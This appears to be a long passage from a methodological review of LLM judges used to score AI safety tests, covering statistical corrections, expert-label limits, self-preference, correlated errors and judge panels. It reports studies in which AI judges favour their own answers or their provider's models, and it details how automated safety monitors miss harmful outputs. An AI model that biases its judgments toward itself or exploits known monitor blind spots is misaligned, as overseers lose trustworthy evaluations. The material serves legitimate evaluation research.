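Experts' agreement with each other is a useful but not strict limit on how closely a judge can match their consensus, because a consensus evens out some of the individual experts' errors. Researchers often treat it as the ceiling. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), a study of programs that label the mood of posts, proposed that agreement between annotators is roughly the upper limit for a classifier. Jin and colleagues write that a judge cannot track expert consensus more closely than the experts track each other. In the suicide-risk study, however, GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus was 0.81, slightly above the clinicians' 0.77 with each other.

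For numerical scores, a standard model of measurement error gives a better estimate. Suppose each expert's score is the true score plus independent random error, and r is the intraclass correlation for one expert. The average of k experts then has a reliability of

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A judge that knew the true scores would have a correlation of √R with the experts' average. The table applies this to the two studies that had three experts and reported intraclass correlations:

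| Scores | r for one expert | Ceiling, √R | Judge's rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, defence | 0.912 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Jin and colleagues, harm | 0.853 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Jafari and colleagues, all scales | 0.269 | 0.72 | not tested |
| Jafari and colleagues, stating limits | 0.087 | 0.47 | not tested |

The comparison in the last column is approximate because a rank correlation is a slightly different measure, but expert disagreement explains very little of the FUSE judge's shortfall. In the psychiatry study, experts disagreed so much that even an ideal judge would get a mediocre score.

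The formula assumes that experts differ only by random error, but the psychiatrists differed systematically. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that may match nobody's clinical judgment. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average more stable but not more correct.

A judge can also exceed the ceiling set by normal levels of expert agreement if it learns the habits of the people who labelled its training data. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports this for programs that read recordings of brain activity. The ceiling did not limit accuracy on one dataset because a single team had labelled it, and a program could learn to imitate that team. The same could happen with a safety judge trained and tested on one team's labels.

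Removing disputed cases also raises the apparent ceiling on judge accuracy. The experts in *FinGuard* discussed their disagreements, revised 108 labels and discarded 30 cases they could not resolve, leaving 1,020. The labels are cleaner as a result, but a judge's accuracy on the remaining cases shows little about how it would handle the disputed ones.

### Missing knowledge or unclear definitions?

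If a judge lacks knowledge, experts should agree with each other but not with the judge, and reference material should help the judge. If the definition of harm is unclear, experts should also disagree with each other, and more specific questions should increase agreement among both people and judges.

Chemistry and biology fit the first explanation best. The experts agreed closely, and the judge ranked answers much less accurately than their agreement would have allowed. The benefit of reference documents in cybersecurity also supports this explanation. Neither result is conclusive. Jin and colleagues compared only GPT-4o-mini with the experts, and a weak judge may fail to apply a detailed scale for reasons other than ignorance of chemistry. The 18-point difference in level could also come partly from the experts' shared professional sense of what counts as a high score, which the written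 scale doesn't convey.

*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) shows how hard these causes are to separate. It used two school biology questions answered by about 800 students. AI graders disagreed with an expert mostly on answers of middling quality. A second expert did not show this pattern, so the grading instructions were clear enough for another specialist. Giving the AI graders more examples from the task reduced the problem, but examples can teach a model either the subject or the marking standard.

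Unclear definitions are a more plausible explanation for regulated advice and much of mental health. The judges disagreed about whether a model should give regulated advice at all, and the psychiatrists disagreed about what a good response should do. *HelpBench* (2026), which scores advice on privacy, safety and security, found the same contrast within one test. Its judge and human scores had a correlation of 0.96 on factual criteria but 0.78 on how the advice was delivered, which is more subjective.

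The capability gap matters if judges make mistakes because they lack technical knowledge, since a more capable target can produce content further beyond what the judge knows, as happened with errors in mathematics. If the problem is a vague definition of harm, it arises whatever the target's ability, and a stronger judge will not settle whose definition to use.

The judges may have passed bad medical replies because they are poor at noticing what a reply leaves out, as Gemini 2.5 Flash was with missing warnings. Disagreement between the clinicians doesn't fully explain the results, because the judges also passed many replies that both clinicians had failed. General medical ignorance is an unlikely cause, because the same models answered 92% to 96% of a set of medical licensing questions correctly. There was also no capability gap, since each model was judging itself and its peers. The suicide-risk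 study is a partial counterexample to the idea that judges miss omissions. When GPT-4o disagreed with the clinicians about whether a chatbot had guided the user to human help, it was more often harsher than more lenient, but its form named the specific things that should have been present.

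## Can a few expert labels correct a weak judge's scores?

Experts cost too much to label every output, and a weak judge makes too many errors to be trusted alone, so statisticians combine the two. The judge scores every output, and experts label a small random sample. Researchers use the average difference between the judge's scores and the experts' labels on that sample to estimate the judge's bias, then subtract it from the judge's overall average. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor. But a poor judge saves very little expert work, which is a problem when the judge is less capable than the model it scores.

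### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much such corrections can save. They give each output a true score of 1 if it is good (correct, or safe) and 0 if it is bad, and define judge bias as the average gap between the judge's score and the true one:

judge bias = share of bad outputs × miss rate − share of good outputs × false alarm rate

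Misses make the target model look safer than it is, and false alarms make it look less safe. For the judge in the worked example with 10,000 outputs, the bias is 5% × 45% − 95% × 5% = −2.5 percentage points, so the target looks 2.5 points less safe than it is.

In practice nobody knows these rates beforehand. Prediction-powered inference, the best-known method of correction, estimates the bias from n outputs that have both an expert label and a judge score, alongside N outputs that have only a judge score:

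estimate = average judge score on the N outputs + average of (expert label − judge score) on the n outputs

The first term is precise because N is large, but it is biased. The second term estimates the bias with its sign reversed, so adding it cancels the bias on average. Suppose the judge calls 92.5% of the outputs safe. On 100 outputs drawn at random, the experts call 95 safe and the judge calls 92 safe. The estimate is 92.5% + 3% = 95.5%, close to the true rate of 95%.

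The experts must label a random sample. If they label only outputs that the judge flagged, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the second term includes the false alarms but none of the misses. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 labels for each model under test. Researchers should also tune the judge's prompt on separate outputs, because a judge tuned on the labelled sample will look more accurate on that sample than on other outputs.

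The second term is noisy, and with a weak judge the noise can outweigh the benefit. In the worked example, combining 100 expert labels with the judge's scores would give an estimate only as precise as the plain average of 68 labels. The usual remedy is to take a weighted average of the prediction-powered estimate and the plain average of the expert labels. With the best weight, the result is never less precise than the plain average alone. In this example, that weight is about one-third on the prediction-powered estimate.

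### Why 85% agreement allows 15 points of bias

A judge that agrees with experts on 85% of outputs is wrong on 15%. It overstates the model's score by 15 points if all the errors are misses, and understates it by 15 points if all are false alarms. Dorner and colleagues prove that either extreme is possible as long as there are enough bad outputs to miss or good outputs to flag.

The judge could overrate one model and underrate another, each by the largest possible error, so without further information it can reliably rank only models whose true scores differ by more than 30 points. Leading models often differ by one or two points. If only its agreement rate with the experts is known, a judge would need to agree with them more than 99% of the time on each model to reliably rank two models that are two points apart.

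When few outputs are harmful in a safety test, a judge's errors can raise the measured harm rate more than they can lower it. If only 5% of a target's outputs are harmful, misses can lower the rate by at most five points, although that would hide all the harm. False alarms could still raise it by as many as 15 points.

Arawjo simulated comparisons between two conditions using uncorrected judge scores. When the conditions did not differ, the tests should have reported a difference 5% of the time. They did so about 37% of the time with a judge whose kappa against human labels was 0.81, which most researchers would consider excellent. Researchers commonly cite agreement that high as their reason for skipping the correction.

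### How a judge can rank better models lower

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge's bias can vary between models in a way that reverses their ranking, using the example of a judge that grades yes-or-no questions by treating its own answers as correct. A bias that was the same for every model would not affect the ranking.

Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and five more, so its true score is 85. It agrees with the judge on the 80 and also on the 15 that both get wrong, because each question has only one wrong answer. The judge therefore gives it 95. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so its true score is 95, but the judge gives it 85 because they agree on only the 80 and the five that both get wrong. A model loses a point for each question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong, so the judge scores the better model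 lower.

The full reversal depends on the better models being right wherever the judge is right, which is only approximately true of real models. Llama 3 70B is 79% accurate on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. When it scored the ten best models on a public leaderboard in July 2024, their order changed a great deal but did not reverse.

A judge that makes many more errors can still rank models almost perfectly if its errors don't depend on which model it is judging. In another of their experiments, a simulated judge had the right answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random, yet the ranking hardly changed.

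A safety judge does not normally answer the harmful request itself, so it has no answer of its own to compare with the target model's. Its errors can still depend on which model it is scoring, as judges' errors did in the mathematics experiments.

### The limit on what a judge can save

Correcting the bias solves the ranking problem if there are enough expert labels. How many labels the judge saves depends on r, the correlation between its verdicts and the true labels across outputs. An r of 0 means that the verdicts carry no information about the truth, and an r of 1 means that they match it perfectly. Dorner and colleagues prove that n expert labels combined with any number of judge scores can do the work of at most

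n × 1 / (1 − r²)

expert labels on their own. An r² of 0.5 doubles their value, and an r² of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. The limit applies to every method that gives the right answer on average, uses yes-or-no scores and draws its labels at random, and the weighted version of prediction-powered inference reaches it. Running the judge on more outputs does not get around it, because those outputs say nothing about how often the judge is wrong.

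The main theorem concerns judges that are no better than the model they score. If the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score, then r² is at most 0.5, so the judge's scores can at most double the value of the expert labels.

The reason is that when the true score is at least as high as the judge's agreement, the judge makes at least as many errors as the model produces bad outputs. If the model produces 500 bad outputs and the judge catches 275, it misses 225. To make at least 500 errors, it must also raise at least 275 false alarms, so at most half of its flags are right. For any judge better than chance, r² cannot exceed the share of its flags that are right multiplied by the share of bad outputs it catches. If the first share is at most one-half, r² is too.

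The judge in the worked example does much worse than this maximum. Its r² is about 0.17, so 100 expert labels combined with its verdicts give the same precision as about 121 labels alone. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts to 100 labels lowers the standard error (the typical size of the random error) in the estimated share of harmful outputs from 2.2 percentage points to 2.0. That is still nearly as large as the 2.5-point bias that the labels were meant to remove. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take roughly 1,600 labels with the judge and 1,900 without.

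Arawjo suggests using a judge only if r² is at least 0.4, where the gain in simulations is about 50%, and abandoning it if r² is below about 0.2. Under that rule, a judge with 93% agreement would not be worth using.

### Tests on MMLU and MT-Bench

Dorner and colleagues measured r on existing benchmarks and calculated the largest factor by which any correction could reduce the number of expert labels needed. On MMLU, they used the judge's own answers in place of the answer key. The factor was below two, often well below, except when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a somewhat weaker model.

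MT-Bench is closer to how people use judges. Experts and GPT-4 had judged the same pairs of chatbot responses from six models. The factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

They also let a judge, Llama 3.1 405B, express uncertainty by giving the probability that it would have chosen an answer itself, instead of marking the answer right or wrong. This always helped, and it raised the factor slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge. The factor stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge.

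These models are now old, and none of the tests measured safety. Their age matters little because the theorem is a mathematical result that applies to a 2026 judge as much as to GPT-4. Whether the theorem's condition holds for safety scores needs closer examination.

### When the condition holds for safety

Dorner and colleagues explicitly include safety benchmarks in their setup, but they explain the condition in terms of ability. In a yes-or-no quiz, the model's true score is its accuracy and the judge's agreement is the judge's accuracy, so the condition means that the judge is less capable than the model. They limit this interpretation to tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

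In a safety test, the true score is the share of outputs that are safe, so it measures the target's behavior rather than its capability. The condition therefore holds whenever harmful outputs are rarer than judge errors, regardless of the capability gap. The worked example has 500 harmful outputs and 700 judge errors, so the factor-of-two limit would apply even if the target were a small, old model and the judge were the best available.

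Harmful outputs are often that rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sampled answers to 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Significantly more requests got at least one harmful answer with repeated sampling than with a single attempt, which suggests that the chance of a harmful answer on any one attempt is often low but not zero. A StrongREJECT judge decided which answers were harmful, so some of the rare cases may be false alarms.

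The table shows how many expert labels 100 labels are worth at different true rates of harm. It compares the judge from the worked example with a much better hypothetical one that misses 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones:

| True share of harmful outputs | Judge from the worked example | Better judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 142 | 453 |
| 5% | 121 | 259 |
| 1% | 105 | 138 |

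Both judges become less useful as the target model becomes safer, even though their error rates stay the same. When 5% of outputs are harmful, the better judge makes fewer errors than there are harmful outputs, and it cuts the number of expert labels needed by more than half. At 1%, its false alarms alone outnumber the harmful outputs, and it saves no more than half. Judges save the most expert work when jailbreaks succeed half the time, and the least on the well-defended models whose safety is hardest to measure.

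The capability gap still matters because it affects how many bad outputs the judge misses. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge's balanced accuracy is at least 50%, r² cannot exceed the share of bad outputs it catches. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B missed 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong mathematics answers, so its r² on that model's mathematics answers was at most 0.17. Combined with the judge's scores, 100 expert labels would therefore have been worth at most about 120 labels alone. A safety judge that missed as much of a strong model's harmful output would help just as little.

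### Ways around the limit

Dorner and colleagues name two situations in which a judge could save more expert labels. The first is a task where judging is much easier than performing, or where there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge. They extend the theorem to judges that make fewer errors than the model. A judge that makes half as many errors can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most four, and one that makes a tenth as many can reduce it by a factor of at most 20.

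Recognising compliance looks like such a task, but for a maximum factor of ten on a target that complies with 1% of harmful requests, the judge could be wrong on no more than 0.2% of outputs. None of the safety judges tested against human labels has an error rate close to that low.

Experts can also get around the limit by labeling some kinds of output at a higher rate than others. In the worked example, they could label 20 randomly chosen outputs that the judge flagged and 80 that it passed, then weight the results by each group's share of the full set. Their 100 labels would be worth about 149 labels instead of 121, because harm is concentrated among the flagged outputs and each label there is more informative.

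Dividing the outputs by subject helped less on MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor stayed below two in all 57 subjects. When Claude judged GPT-4, a weaker model, the factor exceeded two in only six subjects.

### Correcting for known error rates

An older method works directly with the judge's miss and false alarm rates. Epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It takes the formula for the measured share of harmful outputs and solves it for the true share:

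true share = (measured share − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

In the worked example, this gives (7.5% − 5%) / (1 − 0.45 − 0.05) = 5%, which is correct. *SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark of power-seeking behaviour in AI models, applies the formula to its judges' verdicts, using error rates estimated from human-labelled runs.

In the error-rate method, small mistakes in the estimated error rates cause large mistakes in the result. If the false alarm rate were really 5% but the researchers estimated it at 6%, the formula would give 3.1%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the error-rate method when both use the same labels. In the worked example, their formulas imply that the error-rate method with 100 labels would be only about as precise as ignoring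 the judge and using 21 labels.

The method is attractive because a lab could measure a judge's error rates once and apply them to every later model, whereas prediction-powered inference needs new expert labels for each one. Reusing the error rates works only if they are the same for every model the judge scores.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that assumption on multiple-choice questions with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the difference estimated with each of two judges:

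| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Error rates shared between models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Prediction-powered, with labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |

Using the same judge error rates for both models made the already wrong estimate worse, and the true value fell well outside the confidence intervals. Both judges were much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's, on which they did little better than chance. Gemma was the more accurate model, which fits the pattern of judges struggling with stronger targets, but a single pair of models cannot establish the cause. Using expert labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

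A lab that measured its judge's error rates on last year's model and applied them to this year's would be making the same assumption.

### Certifying that a model is safe enough

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use error rates to test only whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They estimate the judge's error rates from a small labelled set, then calculate the share of outputs the judge would flag if the model's failure rate were exactly at the limit. In their worked example, the limit is 5% harmful outputs, and the judge would flag 7.5% of outputs at that rate. They set the threshold below that share to allow for uncertainty in the estimated error rates, and certify the model only if the share the judge actually flags is below the threshold.

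The allowance keeps the chance of certifying an unsafe model at roughly 5%, or whatever level the tester picks, but it also makes safe models fail more often when labels are few. Feng and colleagues derive exactly when the judge is worth including, and the judge in the worked example falls far short of that condition. A tester trying to show that a target with 5% harmful outputs is below a 10% limit would do better to use the expert labels alone.

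They tried the method on safety labels for answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, with two Llama models as judges. With a reliable judge, the test was much better at recognising safe models than with human labels alone, but prediction-powered methods usually did better still. Modelling the error rates is useful mainly because testers can see what kind of mistakes their judge makes and choose a better one.

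The method assumes that the labelled outputs come from the same target and the same mix of requests as the unlabelled ones. It also relies on approximations that become less accurate when failures are rare. If 1% of outputs are harmful, more than a third of random samples of 100 will contain no harmful outputs, and those samples can't be used to estimate the judge's miss rate.

### Limiting how bad the judge can be

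In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a plausible range. They take the range from the labelled data, so it narrows as labels accumulate. The restriction can add some bias, which they accept in return for less noise.

On the Alpaca-7B safety data, this method reduced the average squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and using separate error rates for each group raised the reduction to about 30% when labels were scarce. These gains are useful but don't change the scale of the labelling effort.

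According to their theory, if researchers knew the judge's error rates exactly, the judge would keep getting more useful as it scored more outputs, and the factor-of-two limit would no longer apply. In the worked example, 100 labels plus 9,900 judge verdicts would be worth about 1,800 labels instead of 121. Almost all the expert effort therefore goes into measuring how often the judge is wrong.

Assuming the wrong error rates for the judge biases the estimate, and more data doesn't remove that bias. When failures are rare, the false alarm rate matters more than the miss rate. At a true failure rate of 5%, a one-percentage-point mistake in the false alarm rate biases the estimate 19 times as much as the same mistake in the miss rate. Borrowing error rates from an older target to get the large saving would be risky for a stronger target, because the judge's error rates may differ on it.

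### Correcting a known preference without labels

Some corrections use no expert labels. If a judge is known to favour long answers, researchers can include length in their statistical model, estimate its effect on the judge's choices, and remove it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that this cannot work when the only data are the judge's choices between pairs of answers. A long answer may win because it is good or because it is long, and the same choices fit both explanations. Increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold did not help distinguish them.

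The software still produces a corrected ranking, but the result depends on its built-in assumption that length and quality are unrelated. Xu and colleagues tested 15 judges on factual answers for which this assumption was true by design. The correction helped five cheap judges find more of the five best answers out of 30. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, found 76% of them instead of 56%. The correction did almost nothing for the strongest judges, most of which already found all five. On a set of news summaries where people preferred longer ones, it made the ranking worse.

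One solution is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if it brings the judge's scores closer to them. In tests with ten or more labels, this check never allowed a harmful correction, but it often blocked helpful ones. Another solution is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content, so that any preference between them must be due to length.

The second solution needs no experts and would suit safety judges, which also react to surface features such as apologies and prose style. However, it can only remove preferences that somebody has thought to test for. It will not correct a judge that misses a technical detail, because rewording the answer will not reveal the mistake.

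### What if the experts can't tell?

Every method that removes bias of unknown origin treats the expert labels as the truth. If the experts are wrong, the correction moves the score towards their mistakes. Suppose that 5% of a strong model's outputs are harmful, but experts recognise only 70% of those and never flag a harmless one. The corrected estimate will settle at 3.5%. Adding more labels narrows the error bars around 3.5%, so the wrong figure looks increasingly certain.

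When a judge catches harm that the experts overlook, the correction counts the flag as a false alarm and subtracts it. A judge stronger than the experts would therefore score no better after correction than one that missed the same harms they did.

Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply to any imperfect rater, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. The same reasoning extends to experts whose error rate exceeds the rate of harmful outputs. Researchers would then need better experts to correct them, and for the most capable models such experts may not exist. Feng and colleagues list noisy human labels as an unsolved problem for their method, particularly in safety, where qualified people disagree about what counts as harm.

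Reliable labels can take many hours of expert work even in mathematics, where the truth is not in dispute. At the pace of the *Hard2Verify* graders, labelling 100 solutions would take 150 hours for each model tested, before any review. A mathematician can check a proof by reading it, but an expert might have to carry out a dangerous procedure to find out whether it works, and doing so is usually illegal or too dangerous.

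## Does a stronger judge, or a panel of judges, solve the problem?

Neither a stronger judge nor a panel of judges fully solves the problem. Stronger judges make fewer mistakes on most tests, but no stronger judge exists for the most capable model. The most capable models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other, which limits how many errors a panel can correct by voting.

### Who grades safety tests in 2026

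Academic benchmarks such as HarmBench, whose classifier is built on a 2023 model, come with a fixed judge so that researchers can compare results across papers. Other academic researchers choose open models they can run themselves. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) uses LLaMA Guard 3 8B, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B to judge the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, and flags a result if the judges' average kappa is below 0.6.

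*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) uses a majority vote of Qwen3.5-27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. All three agreed on only about 22% of roughly 280,000 responses. Three judges choosing between two labels at random would all agree 25% of the time. Chance agreement would be lower if some rubrics allow more than two labels, but a majority vote among judges that disagree this often is a weak basis for a headline result.

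Developers can grade with their newest models and replace the grader when they have a better one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that graders, policies and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare its scores with those in older cards. The sections on harmful requests and jailbreaks explain what the scores measure, such as whether a response could meaningfully help someone cause harm. They do not name the grading models or report how often those models agree with people, so readers can't tell how capable the grader was compared with the target. Some outside researchers disclose more. The FUSE team, for example, named its judge and had experts check a sample of the scores.

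Changing the judge can change the scores even when the target stays the same. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes a case at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. A vendor upgraded the model behind one of the company's judges, and the share of responses passing a factual accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The change in the judge caused the drop, not a change in the responses. A fixed judge avoids such jumps, but its errors may grow as targets improve. Running the old and new judges on the same saved outputs would show how much of a change in scores comes from the judge.

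### What a stronger judge adds

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) compared 37 general models as judges. The test had 534 items, mostly answers that a person had labelled for a specific problem such as harmful advice, illegal activity or a successful jailbreak. Of the models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, only Qwen2.5 7B passed the first round of accuracy tests. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1 (F1 reflects both misses and false alarms). Qwen2.5 14B and several open models with at least 32 billion parameters also matched the labels well.

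The larger judges made better use of detailed instructions and gave better explanations. Biskupski and Kleber rated up to 98% of GPT-4o's explanations as high quality, compared with 80% to 86% of Qwen2.5 7B's.

The study is good evidence for basic tasks, but it hardly tests the capability gap, because most of the answers came from models weaker than GPT-4o. One person supplied all the labels, and only 34 items were jailbreaks. A judge's size also doesn't reliably predict how well it will do elsewhere. Qwen2.5 7B scored at least 0.85 in the first round, but it missed 83% of harmful responses in Gao's comparison, which used a different prompt and different data.

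Some strong models won't judge harmful material. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop three of OpenAI's reasoning models because content filters blocked it, and Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to judge it.

Even a judge far more capable than the target can disagree with people about harm. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) collected responses from three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to 984 prompts. Pairs of students ranked the three responses to each prompt by harmfulness, and so did GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Rank-biased overlap, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.53 to 0.60 between the large models and the students but 0.70 to 0.79 between the large models themselves. The students also found more of the responses harmful than the large models did.

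Missing technical knowledge is an unlikely cause of the disagreement, because Atil and colleagues left out misinformation, which takes outside knowledge to recognise. Part of the disagreement comes from the task itself. Two of the researchers also ranked 85 of the prompts, and they scored only 0.66 against the students, about the same as Claude. Still, the judges agreed with each other more than with people, so a second model's agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

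### Judges that favour their own answers

A developer could have its newest model grade itself, which removes the capability gap but may introduce self-preference, a bias toward the model's own answers. This bias is hard to measure, since a strong model may choose its own answers because they are better.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* by comparing answers of similar quality. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models to 100 everyday questions, and kept pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. The researchers counted how often each model chose its own answer both times and subtracted, as a baseline, how often it chose a designated answer when other models had written both.

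LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. In all, eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three had almost no bias. The quality of a model's answers did not predict its bias. Six of the 13 models that could reliably tell good answers from bad ones favoured their own by at least nine percentage points.

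A judge can have a bias score near zero without being fair. Llama 3.2 3B had no measurable bias, but only because it almost never chose the same answer in both orders.

The questions were not about safety, and two models decided which answers were equally good, so their preferences affect the results. Still, the study gives no reason to expect a more capable judge to be more neutral, and some judges in the medical study were lenient towards their own provider's model. But general leniency can look like self-preference. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal writing, Gemini 3 Pro scored its own work 0.62 points higher than three other judges did on average, but it scored most of the models generously.

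### Shared blind spots

Choosing a different model as the judge does not guarantee independence, because two models can have similar gaps in their knowledge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how alike two models are with a quantity they call CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

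Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would give the same answer if their errors were unrelated. Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. They would both be right on 49% and both wrong on 9%. When both were wrong, they would pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, which adds 3%, so expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

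Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the questions. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, though Qwen2.5-7B got 41% of the multiple-choice questions right and Llama 3.1 70B got 51%.

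The adjusted effect was generally weaker for larger judges, which counts in their favour. But the researchers also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. A stronger judge may therefore know more but still miss the same problems that a strong target misses. This evidence is correlational. Because it comes from knowledge questions, it applies more to checking whether technical content works than to recognising a refusal.

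### When votes cancel errors and when they repeat them

Suppose each judge misses 20% of harmful outputs, and a panel flags an output when most of its judges do. The table shows the panel's miss rate if the judges' errors are unrelated, and if half of each judge's misses are of a kind that no judge on the panel recognises:

| | One judge | Three judges | Nine judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 20% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
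| Half the misses shared | 20% | 13.1% | 10.1% |

Majority voting removes the mistakes that differ between judges, so with nine judges almost all the remaining misses are shared. But when each judge misses most of a strong target's errors, a panel could catch fewer of them than a single judge. Qwen2.5-72B missed 83% of a strong target's errors in mathematics. Three judges with that miss rate would miss 92% by majority vote if their mistakes were unrelated.

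Statisticians summarise the overlap as a number of effective votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges provided the equivalent of about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would provide at most 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges had made errors at the same rates but independently, the panel would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

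The comparison with the best judge is slightly unfair to panels, because Kohli used the correct answers to identify that judge, and researchers usually don't have them. The test also deliberately included items on which 100 human annotators were divided, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable interpretations.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ran a similar test with newer judges and included safety data. Each judge chose the better of two answers, and the researchers compared its choice with a reference label. The table gives accuracy on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general test of judges, and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training:

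| Panel | General: average judge | General: panel vote | Safety: average judge | Safety: panel vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 70.5% | 65% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 93.3% | 71% | 68.0% |
| Six frontier models and the five open ones | 78% | 91.5% | 67% | 71.3% |

On the safety pairs, the frontier judges lost most of their lead, and the combined vote of the three strongest judges was less accurate than those judges were on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60, so their three votes provided about as much information as 1.4 independent votes. The differences between the panels are too small for 300 pairs to show which panel is best. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, since a wrong label causes every judge that answers correctly to be marked wrong.

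On the general pairs, the errors of frontier and small models were barely correlated (0.07). Small models therefore add more independent judgments to a panel, but those judgments are less accurate, and the mixed panel did slightly worse than the three strongest judges.

Panels can closely match human judgments when people find the task easy. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority vote of five models agreed with the consensus of three annotators on 92.2% of 500 responses. The kappa was 0.82, close to the 0.84 among the annotators. The judges were unanimous on about two-thirds of their harmfulness verdicts, so a single judge might have done nearly as well.

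Researchers can use unanimity among judges to help decide which outputs to send to experts. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle risk, each of five judges was right on 63% to 74% of 243 samples. When all five agreed, they were right on 84 of 86 samples. But they disagreed on nearly two-thirds of the samples, and the accuracy figure for unanimous verdicts is too high if the panel's verdicts helped set the reference labels.

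### MagicSchool and the cost of unanimity

A panel's voting rule determines which errors it reduces. If three judges each miss 20% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated, the results are:

| The panel flags an output when | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| any judge flags it | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| most judges flag it | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| all judges flag it | 48.8% | 0.01% |

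*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses the first rule, so its panel accepts database code only if every judge approves. MagicSchool needed the last rule because false alarms were overwhelming its analysts. Its second model re-examined 140,000 failures reported over six months and did not confirm 94% of them.

Rohlfs and colleagues revised 21 judges, each of which checks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or flattering a student. Most of the judges now score the same response up to five times and flag it only if it fails every time. The team also picked the best model for each judge and rewrote the rubrics so that only clear, serious failures count.

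The revised judges raised 88 flags on 2,482 invented test cases, down from 4,002. Correct flags rose from 24 to 43, so precision increased from 0.6% to 48.9%. The revised judges also caught all 570 responses in a separate set of deliberately severe failures.

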